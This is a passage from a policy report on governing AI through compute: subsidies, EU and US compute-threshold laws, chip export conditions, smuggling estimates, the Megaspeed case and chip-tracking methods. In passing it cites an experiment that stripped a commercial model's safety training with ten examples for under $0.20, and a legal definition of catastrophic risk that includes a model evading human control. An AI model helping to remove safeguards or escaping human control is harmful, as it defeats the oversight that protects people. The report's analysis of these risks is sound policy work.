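Supporters reply that the subsidy is meant to change who does the research. This is a good answer if the subsidised research is worth more to the public than the work it displaces. Customers who drop out when rents rise were barely willing to pay $3 an hour, so the displaced work was worth about that much to them. A medical study with published results could easily be worth more, because people who did not pay for it also benefit. The argument is weaker for a start-up that keeps its results private.

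A compute subsidy fails altogether if the user would have rented the same chips without it. The user's demand has not changed, so nobody else is displaced, but the government has paid for research that would have happened anyway. The British cloud pilot tries to avoid this by scoring each application on the difference that support would make. Applicants know what answer officials want, so a better guide may be whether similar companies that were rejected went ahead without support.

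### What the programmes have achieved

Operators mostly report how many people they serve. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* counts about 1,000 projects in Isambard-AI's first year and reports that every call for access was oversubscribed. NSF counts over 800 projects in the American pilot and thinks that many "may have been difficult or impossible" without it. These figures confirm that researchers want free computing, but they do not show how many of the projects would have found chips elsewhere or what the work was worth.

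The British cloud pilot could produce better evidence. The government has arranged for outside evaluators to survey and interview both successful and unsuccessful applicants. It also planned to hold a ballot among eligible companies if too many applied. Chance would then decide which of them received the computing, so any large gap between the winners' and losers' later results would probably be due to the computing.

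With only 20 winners in the pilot, however, the evaluators can detect only a big effect. If they also followed 20 losers and half of those completed their projects, about 16 of the 20 winners would have to complete theirs before the evaluators could be reasonably sure that the difference was not luck. The comparison would be less reliable if companies left the evaluation, which they may do at any time, or if losers on the reserve list got computing in a later round. The partial lottery in the larger open access call could provide a second test if officials track the projects that lost the draw.

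## Attaching safety conditions to compute

Governments can also use computing power to impose safety rules on the companies that have the most of it. Laws in the European Union, California and New York place extra duties on developers that train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Some researchers also want governments to supply chips only to companies or countries that accept safety rules.

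### What the thresholds require

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

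The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or it becomes known that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. A company planning a very large run may therefore have to report it before training ends. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it bears the burden of proof, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the same category if it judges the model equally capable.

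Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It made its first demands for information within about a month. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The companies questioned included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

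The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or evading human control.

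Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a "large" developer, one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it tests for dangerous abilities, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights from theft. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

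New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue tests. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller developers also break the law if they hide an incident, but these fines apply only to large developers.

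The original RAISE Act had no revenue test. According to JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered smaller models that a developer had trained to imitate a large one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amendment added a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The test spares small companies paperwork, but it also leaves out a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing yet. Such a company could easily afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs roughly $260 million at the rental price used earlier.

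None of these laws requires a developer to ask permission before training. New York comes closest, because a large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not include evidence that the model is safe.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows how big a model is and how much text its developer trained it on can estimate its training compute:

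training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Nearly all of a model's parameters are its weights. To make its prediction for each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token needs about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens.

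PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

That is less than a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold and just below 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a model that can generate text as general-purpose.

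A borderline case is harder. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But the EU also counts fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the compute that goes into synthetic data, meaning text that another model writes for use in training. Writing takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so if a model with 200 billion parameters wrote 3 trillion of the tokens, the company has to add

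2 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is now 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If the other model generated 6 trillion tokens and the company discarded half of them, counting the discarded text as well could bring the total to 1.14 × 10²⁵. Developers object partly because of this record-keeping. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, asks the EU to stop tracking compute for synthetic data, arguing that developers cannot feasibly separate the part that ends up in the final model. If the EU agreed, this company's total would fall back below the threshold without any change to its model.

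The table shows how compute and revenue together determine a developer's duties.

| Training compute and developer | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, any developer | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | None |
| 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, any developer | Systemic-risk duties as well | None |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue of $50 million | Systemic-risk duties as well | Short report on each model, incident reports |
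| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue of $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties as well | Also a safety framework and risk summaries; in New York, a disclosure statement |

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $26 million at the same rental price, so a well-funded European start-up can have the same duties as Google.

### How well size predicts danger

Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a broader criticism based on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download these models, and some are small enough to run on a home computer. They may fall below the compute thresholds from the start, and users can modify them later without a regulator noticing.

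Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If that figure isn't available to them, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, Freshfields reports. That much compute costs about $9 million. The rule works for a company that substantially retrains a model, but it doesn't cover someone who removes the safeguards for 20 cents.

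Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is useful mainly because it is known in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Tests for dangerous abilities are more direct, but they have to come later and may miss abilities nobody thought to look for. On this view, a threshold only selects the models that deserve a closer look. This is a good defence of the reporting duties in Europe and America, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a company. Banning models above the same threshold would need much better evidence that larger models are more dangerous.

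Another difficulty is that developers increasingly improve models after the main training run. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly address this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. They do not count the compute that a finished model uses to reason before answering. The 100-billion-parameter model above uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, one fifty-millionth of the EU's threshold. A user can therefore have the model reason much longer about a hard problem, and get a better answer, without affecting its legal status.

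Compute thresholds also need revising, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower them. France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting thresholds whenever a model matches the test results of earlier leading models with less compute, which would mean lowering them.

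Both sides have a point. Raising the threshold keeps the law focused on the few largest developers, while lowering it keeps the law focused on a fixed level of ability. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission can change the figure without new legislation but had not committed to doing so as of April 2026, even though tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. California requires its technology department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

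### Supplying chips only to those who accept safety rules

Governments can use a threshold to decide whom to regulate, and companies might cooperate to keep their access to chips. The American export rules described earlier already come with conditions, but these mostly concern ownership, resale, theft and supply to American buyers. A company can meet them without testing whether its models are dangerous.

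Belfield would go much further. A developer that wanted a very large cluster would have to tell the government about its biggest training runs in advance. Over time it might have to submit a risk assessment and get approval, as operators do for rocket launches. It would also have to allow audits of its data centres, share the results of safety tests and protect its model weights. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

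Such a condition works if the chips are worth more to the company than the cost of complying. Renting 40,000 chips costs roughly $1 billion a year. If audits, tests and better security cost $20 million, they add 2% to that bill, and few companies would give up the chips to save that money. A company might still refuse if it thought inspectors would leak its methods to competitors.

Belfield proposes a similar bargain for countries. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each country regulated its developers properly. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a register of chips and random audits, which are much easier to introduce than safety features built into the chips.

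Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to stop large training runs. Their "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits on chip production and sales with a register of who holds the chips, and eventually with hardware that cannot exceed a set amount of computing. They mention two thresholds that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny, 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster. A cluster at the second threshold contains about 100,000 H100s and, at 40% utilisation, would pass the first in three days. Smaller clusters could also pass it by running for longer, so a government enforcing the training threshold would have to watch much smaller clusters, or check what the large ones were doing.

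### The argument for limits enforced through chips

The argument for such limits has four premises: that the most advanced models need a great deal of compute concentrated in a few places, that governments can detect this compute and deny access to it, that denying access mainly affects dangerous projects, and that enough governments would agree to take part. If any of these is false, the limits will either fail or do more harm than their supporters expect.

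Frontier models have so far needed concentrated compute. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, released in 2019, and Belfield thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. He concludes that regulators could focus on five to ten companies. But he acknowledges that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train with far less of it or across many small sites. Reasoning at run time also weakens the premise that frontier models need concentrated compute, because a company can spread this work over ordinary data centres that no training limit covers. Inference for millions of users still needs a lot of chips, so a government could regulate those too, but it would then be supervising a much larger part of the economy.

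**Governments can detect compute and deny access to it.** The supply chain supports this premise, since many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each kind of restricted equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. It is harder to know what chips are doing than where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre, install cameras to prevent anyone from secretly moving them, and then account for how the operator uses its chip-hours.

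The inspectors need not identify every task, but they do have to leave too few chip-hours unexplained for a forbidden run. Suppose that a country has 100,000 H100s and runs them at 40% utilisation. In a year they complete

100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 8% of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the chip-hours to rule it out, and over 99% to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart judge that verifying a training limit is difficult and that most of the technical methods need years of research. They still think countries could verify many kinds of agreement soon, because physical access can make up for missing technology and employees can report violations. But a country that allows such access has to give up a good deal of secrecy.

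Denying chips is also a slow punishment. A country that already has 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, while an embargo would take years to reduce its computing capacity. The threat of losing future chips can deter a government that plans to stay at the frontier for a long time, but it does much less to deter one that believes a single model would give it a decisive advantage.

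**Denying compute mainly affects dangerous projects.** A high threshold supports this premise because it exempts hospitals, universities and nearly all companies. Sastry and colleagues likewise recommend exempting small-scale computing. But a compute limit still stops some useful work and misses some threats, since a large run can produce a harmless weather model and a small one can produce a dangerous system. Supporters accept these errors to stop models whose dangers nobody can predict, so their case will mainly persuade people who think such models are likely.

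Gomes adds that restrictions fall hardest on poorer countries. He cites research that found AI chips in the public cloud data centres of only 30 countries. If governments also restrict open-weight models, he argues, people elsewhere will become more dependent on foreign cloud companies or turn to unsupervised alternatives. His evidence that they will turn to unsupervised alternatives is mixed. Chip smuggling does show that buyers try to get round restrictions. He also points to the growth of Hugging Face, a site that hosted over two million public models by 2025, but it grew while governments did not restrict most open-weight models. Its growth shows how hard a later restriction would be to enforce, but is weak evidence that restrictions cause people to take more risks. Governments could address his concern by combining restrictions with subsidised access to supervised clusters, which he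 also expects to keep more activity visible.

Smaller countries that depend on American chips have a strong reason to accept safety conditions. China would be harder to persuade because it has its own chipmakers and the United States already denies it the best chips, however its companies behave. Threatening to withhold those chips would add no pressure unless Washington also made a believable promise to supply them in return for good conduct. Even that might not be enough, since Beijing held back large-scale imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them.

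Supporters answer that rivals have agreed to limits on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that governments may change their minds once the risks become more obvious. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will from the start, so their work shows how countries could check an agreement, not whether they would sign one. An agreement may also come too late. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If the forecast is right, only a simple agreement among a few governments, with human inspectors, could be ready in time.

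That route has some advantages. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. They also suggest that if the United States kept a large enough lead, it could for a while control the most advanced development through domestic law, without a treaty.

### Who would control access

The concentration that makes chips easy to regulate would also give great power to whoever regulates them. Sastry and colleagues list this among the main risks of governing AI through compute. A government with the power to refuse chips to reckless companies could also use it against companies that compete with its friends or criticise its policies.

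Safety conditions can also protect established companies from competition. A required assessment that costs $5 million regardless of a model's size would add 2% to the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but 19% to the cost of one of 10²⁵ FLOP. Large companies can also afford lawyers to help shape the rules. The revenue tests in California and New York reduce this problem, but they also exempt some start-ups with very large models. A government could instead apply the safety duties to everyone above the threshold and pay for small companies' assessments.

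Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could run the largest training projects jointly with private companies. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the projects to a few technology companies or one state. The partnership would spread control among several governments. But it would also put the most powerful models in one project, where a single theft or a secret agreement among its leaders could do more damage than it would among competing developers. Countries outside the alliance would have no obvious reason to trust the project.

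Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments restrict compute in advance only for risks serious enough to justify it, protect privacy, regularly review which chips they control, and give the people affected procedural protection. For access to chips, this protection would mean published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and an independent appeal. American export licences are a poor starting point because they are largely exempt from court review. If Congress wanted to make access to chips conditional on safety, it could write the conditions into a separate law and let companies that lose access challenge the decision in court.

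## Enforcing the rules: tracking chips, checking customers and detecting diversion

An export ban, a quota or a licence condition works only if the government can find out when someone breaks it. For AI chips, an enforcement agency needs to know where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them. No single company knows all of this. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tells Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. Someone could divert it at any of these sales.

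| Who | What they can tell the agency | What they often don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Serial numbers and the first buyer | Who bought the chip later |
| Server maker or distributor | The next buyer and the delivery address | What happened after delivery |
| Customs | Declared shipments between countries | Whether the declaration was true |
| Data centre | Installed chips, power use and main tenants | The tenants' own customers |
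| Cloud provider | Who pays, and for how many chip-hours | Who ultimately controls the customer |

BIS pieces these facts together from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions of violations and inspections abroad. It has few resources for the job, which Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* attributes to a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, about the price of 150 B300 servers on China's grey market. That money would cover all the goods BIS controls.

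### How many chips reach China

Researchers count the known cases of chip smuggling and estimate the rest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, based on indictments and press investigations. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than one.) Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

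The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The total is about 600,000 if the known cases are half of it, and 1.5 million if they are a fifth. The known cases also include allegations that no court has tested, so even the low end is uncertain.

*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gave an earlier estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Part of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. For instance, several sellers may have advertised the same chips.

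Customs records give a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 64,000 chips. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two countries classify goods, and the figures cover only one route.

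An AI model can also contain evidence of which chips its developer used. Developers fill a new model with pseudorandom numbers before training it, and the pattern depends partly on the type of chip. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports the researcher Will Depue's finding that traces of this pattern can survive training. He identified the right hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, then found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the companies used Blackwells, but not that anyone smuggled them, because the companies could have rented chips abroad.

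Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". Its spokesman told Tom's Hardware (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*) that the diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one per cent. But court cases include only smuggling that prosecutors have detected and decided to pursue. For Epoch AI's figure of 300,000 to be half a per cent of Nvidia's chips, the company would need to have sold the equivalent of 60 million H100s.

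### Prosecutions and what they deter

American prosecutors have brought several large cases since late 2025. In November 2025 they indicted three people accused of smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 they charged three more with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October police arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. He faces up to 20 years in prison.

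These are still accusations, but The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that a broker has pleaded guilty in New York in a case over $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August over exports of B300s to China.

dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* summarises a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice Departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. The departments also say fines have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export-control cases, so it is weak evidence about chip enforcement.

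Seizing goods will not by itself deter smugglers. At the prices given earlier, a smuggler pays at most $1.2 million for a B300 server and sells it in China for about $3 million. Ignoring other costs, the smuggler breaks even if 40% of the servers arrive, so the authorities would have to stop more than 60% to make the trade unprofitable. Prison sentences and the loss of future supplies matter more, especially to a distributor with a large lawful business.

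### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began in 2023 as an offshore unit of the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia and rented computing power to Chinese companies. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* names Alibaba as Megaspeed's largest customer. Renting was not clearly illegal at the time, but investigators suspect that Megaspeed also moved chips to China.

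The table separates official statements and actions from press reports. It draws on the joint statement, Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation | Official statement |
| September 2024 | American officials visit a Malaysian subsidiary's data centre and find some chips still in boxes | Press report, via UDN |
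| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Official statement |
| June 2025 to early 2026 | The Malaysian subsidiary keeps receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips | Press allegation; Nvidia says Commerce gave permission |
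| Late 2025 | Commerce hands the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contact its agents | Official statement for the handover, press report for the lawyers' role; Commerce says it followed procedure |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List | Official action |

Press estimates of what Megaspeed may have helped move to China range from about $2 billion to at least $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion. Megaspeed's place on the Entity List does not establish that it broke the rules, because BIS can list a company without proving a crime in court.

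A company that planned to ship chips to China might leave them in their boxes, but so might a company waiting for electricity. To check, an inspector could record the serial numbers, then return a few months later and ask to see the same chips.

The case became a scandal in October 2026, when The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China's government denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, admitted an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors. The affair is a reason to look closely at Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, but it doesn't show that any chips went to China.

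On 17 November, while Huang was out of office, the board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. According to NVIDIA, three directors sit on it, led by Suzanne Nora Johnson, and it will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company's trade compliance and national security teams report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive, so compliance staff can raise a problem that the chief executive would prefer to ignore.

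It is unclear whether the committee can stop a sale, and Nvidia did not immediately answer when asked, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*. Governance experts have also questioned the independence of the whole board, which reinstated Huang less than a week after saying it did not intend to. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) adds that California's justice department has asked Nvidia whether chips or secrets may have gone to China and whether the company misled investors.

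### Checking customers

Know-your-customer checks are meant to stop diversion before a chip leaves the seller. Avellar recommends that exporters use software to search company filings for links to restricted organisations, and compare a buyer's declared use with its actual business. For example, a new company with no data centre and no customers should have to explain an order for 5,000 chips.

These checks work at the time of sale, but they don't reveal what happens afterwards. They can also miss Chinese involvement if they cover only a company's owners. Nvidia defended Megaspeed partly by pointing out that it had no Chinese shareholders, yet its largest customer was Chinese. The November rule on remote access therefore makes sellers look at a data centre's customers as well as its owners.

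Licences can require the buyer to check its own customers too. Under the January 2026 rule for the H200, an exporter has to certify that its Chinese buyer will screen users to keep the chips from China's military. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that CNAS analysts doubt that anyone can verify this, since chips can change hands once inside China. BIS can punish a false certificate by refusing further licences, but it has to detect it first.

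Reporting requirements can let officials compare a data centre's chip imports with its power use. In November Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA. Suppose an operator has imported 10,000 AI chips that need 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. At full load they would draw 25 megawatts. If the site draws only 10 megawatts, as many as 6,000 chips may be missing.

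But the chips may also be idle. The security firm Lava found more than 12,000 chips worldwide whose monitoring software was visible on the internet, and nearly 60% of them were idle at the time. Low power use is therefore a good reason to inspect a site, but it isn't enough to accuse the owner.

### How many sites to inspect

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre, so it helps to know how many visits are enough. Suppose they choose sites at random, a share *d* of the sites has missing chips, and a visit always reveals the problem. The chance that *n* visits all fail to find such a site is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. To find at least one with 90% probability, this chance must be no more than 0.1, so

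*n* ≥ ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − *d*).

If 5% of sites have missing chips, the formula gives 2.303 ÷ 0.0513 ≈ 44.9, or 45 visits. The last column of the table assumes that a visit reveals missing chips only half the time, which halves *d*.

| Sites with missing chips | Visits needed if each visit is reliable | Visits needed if each visit works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 22 |
| 10% | 22 | 45 |
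| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |

The formula assumes many sites. With only 200 sites, 10 of which have missing chips, inspectors need 41 reliable visits instead of 45. If all the missing chips come from a single site, they need to visit 180 of the 200. A tip that narrows the search to 20 sites reduces that to 18 visits, so intelligence and customs data can save more money than a bigger inspection team.

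The same calculation works inside a building. If a tenth of a site's 10,000 chips are gone, an inspector can have a 90% chance of noticing without counting them all, by picking 22 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asking to see those chips.

Inspection visits have to be unpredictable, because an operator who knows the date can prepare. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill lists "periodic" inspections as one way to comply, without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but Avellar warns that an operator could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

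### Locating a chip by the delay of its signals

A cheaper way to check a chip's location regularly is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip replies with a digital signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. An operator cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply is only a reason to investigate, because the network may be busy or the operator may have delayed the reply.

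CSET compared this method with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and other ways to locate a chip. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals passed. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them.

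The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to notice that a chip has moved to another company's data centre in the same city. The method also doesn't reveal who is renting the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that the same chip in Singapore might be doing work for an American firm, or a middleman with Chinese connections might be using it for training. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't be located this way because they are switched off. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports that American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments.

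Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. Customers install it themselves, and it monitors the condition of their chips and can estimate their location from network delays. On 30 November Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, so that the company could confirm chips' identity and location during BIS audits. It also promised physical checks after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, and Voltgrid News reports that the company has given no start date.

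The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about four days of Nvidia's current output. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that participation had been voluntary except for some companies in South-East Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every user's location data. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, so BIS would need to see the raw results or rely on an independent auditor. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit such auditors, but no accreditation scheme exists yet.

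### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make these voluntary measures mandatory. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced AI chip exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion. As worded, the bill would not require the mechanism on chips already abroad until someone moved or resold them.

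The bill leaves the method to the department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies and timed signals as the options. The department can therefore adopt better methods later, but it could also accept written assurances, which would add little to the certificates exporters already sign.

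Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the same defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act. If that bill becomes law before the end of the year, the one-year deadline will fall in late 2027.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this account, but its announcement on 30 November makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that researchers have also demonstrated the method on H100s.

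Governments could also check how customers use chips, but some of the tools are far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates cloud providers' billing records as currently deployable, along with power monitoring if the aim is only to find large clusters. Know-your-customer checks for cloud computing rank one step lower, mainly because a customer can spread its work over several providers.

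Software that recognises AI training from a machine's power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in tests, and Ansari considers it deployable where customers cooperate. Even then, false alarms would be common. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs, and the software misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 9 training runs and 50 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

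Meters built into chips to count their operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have them. Ansari argues that the aim should be hardware that reveals tampering, since no chip can resist every attack by a determined state.

### Privacy, security flaws and lost sales

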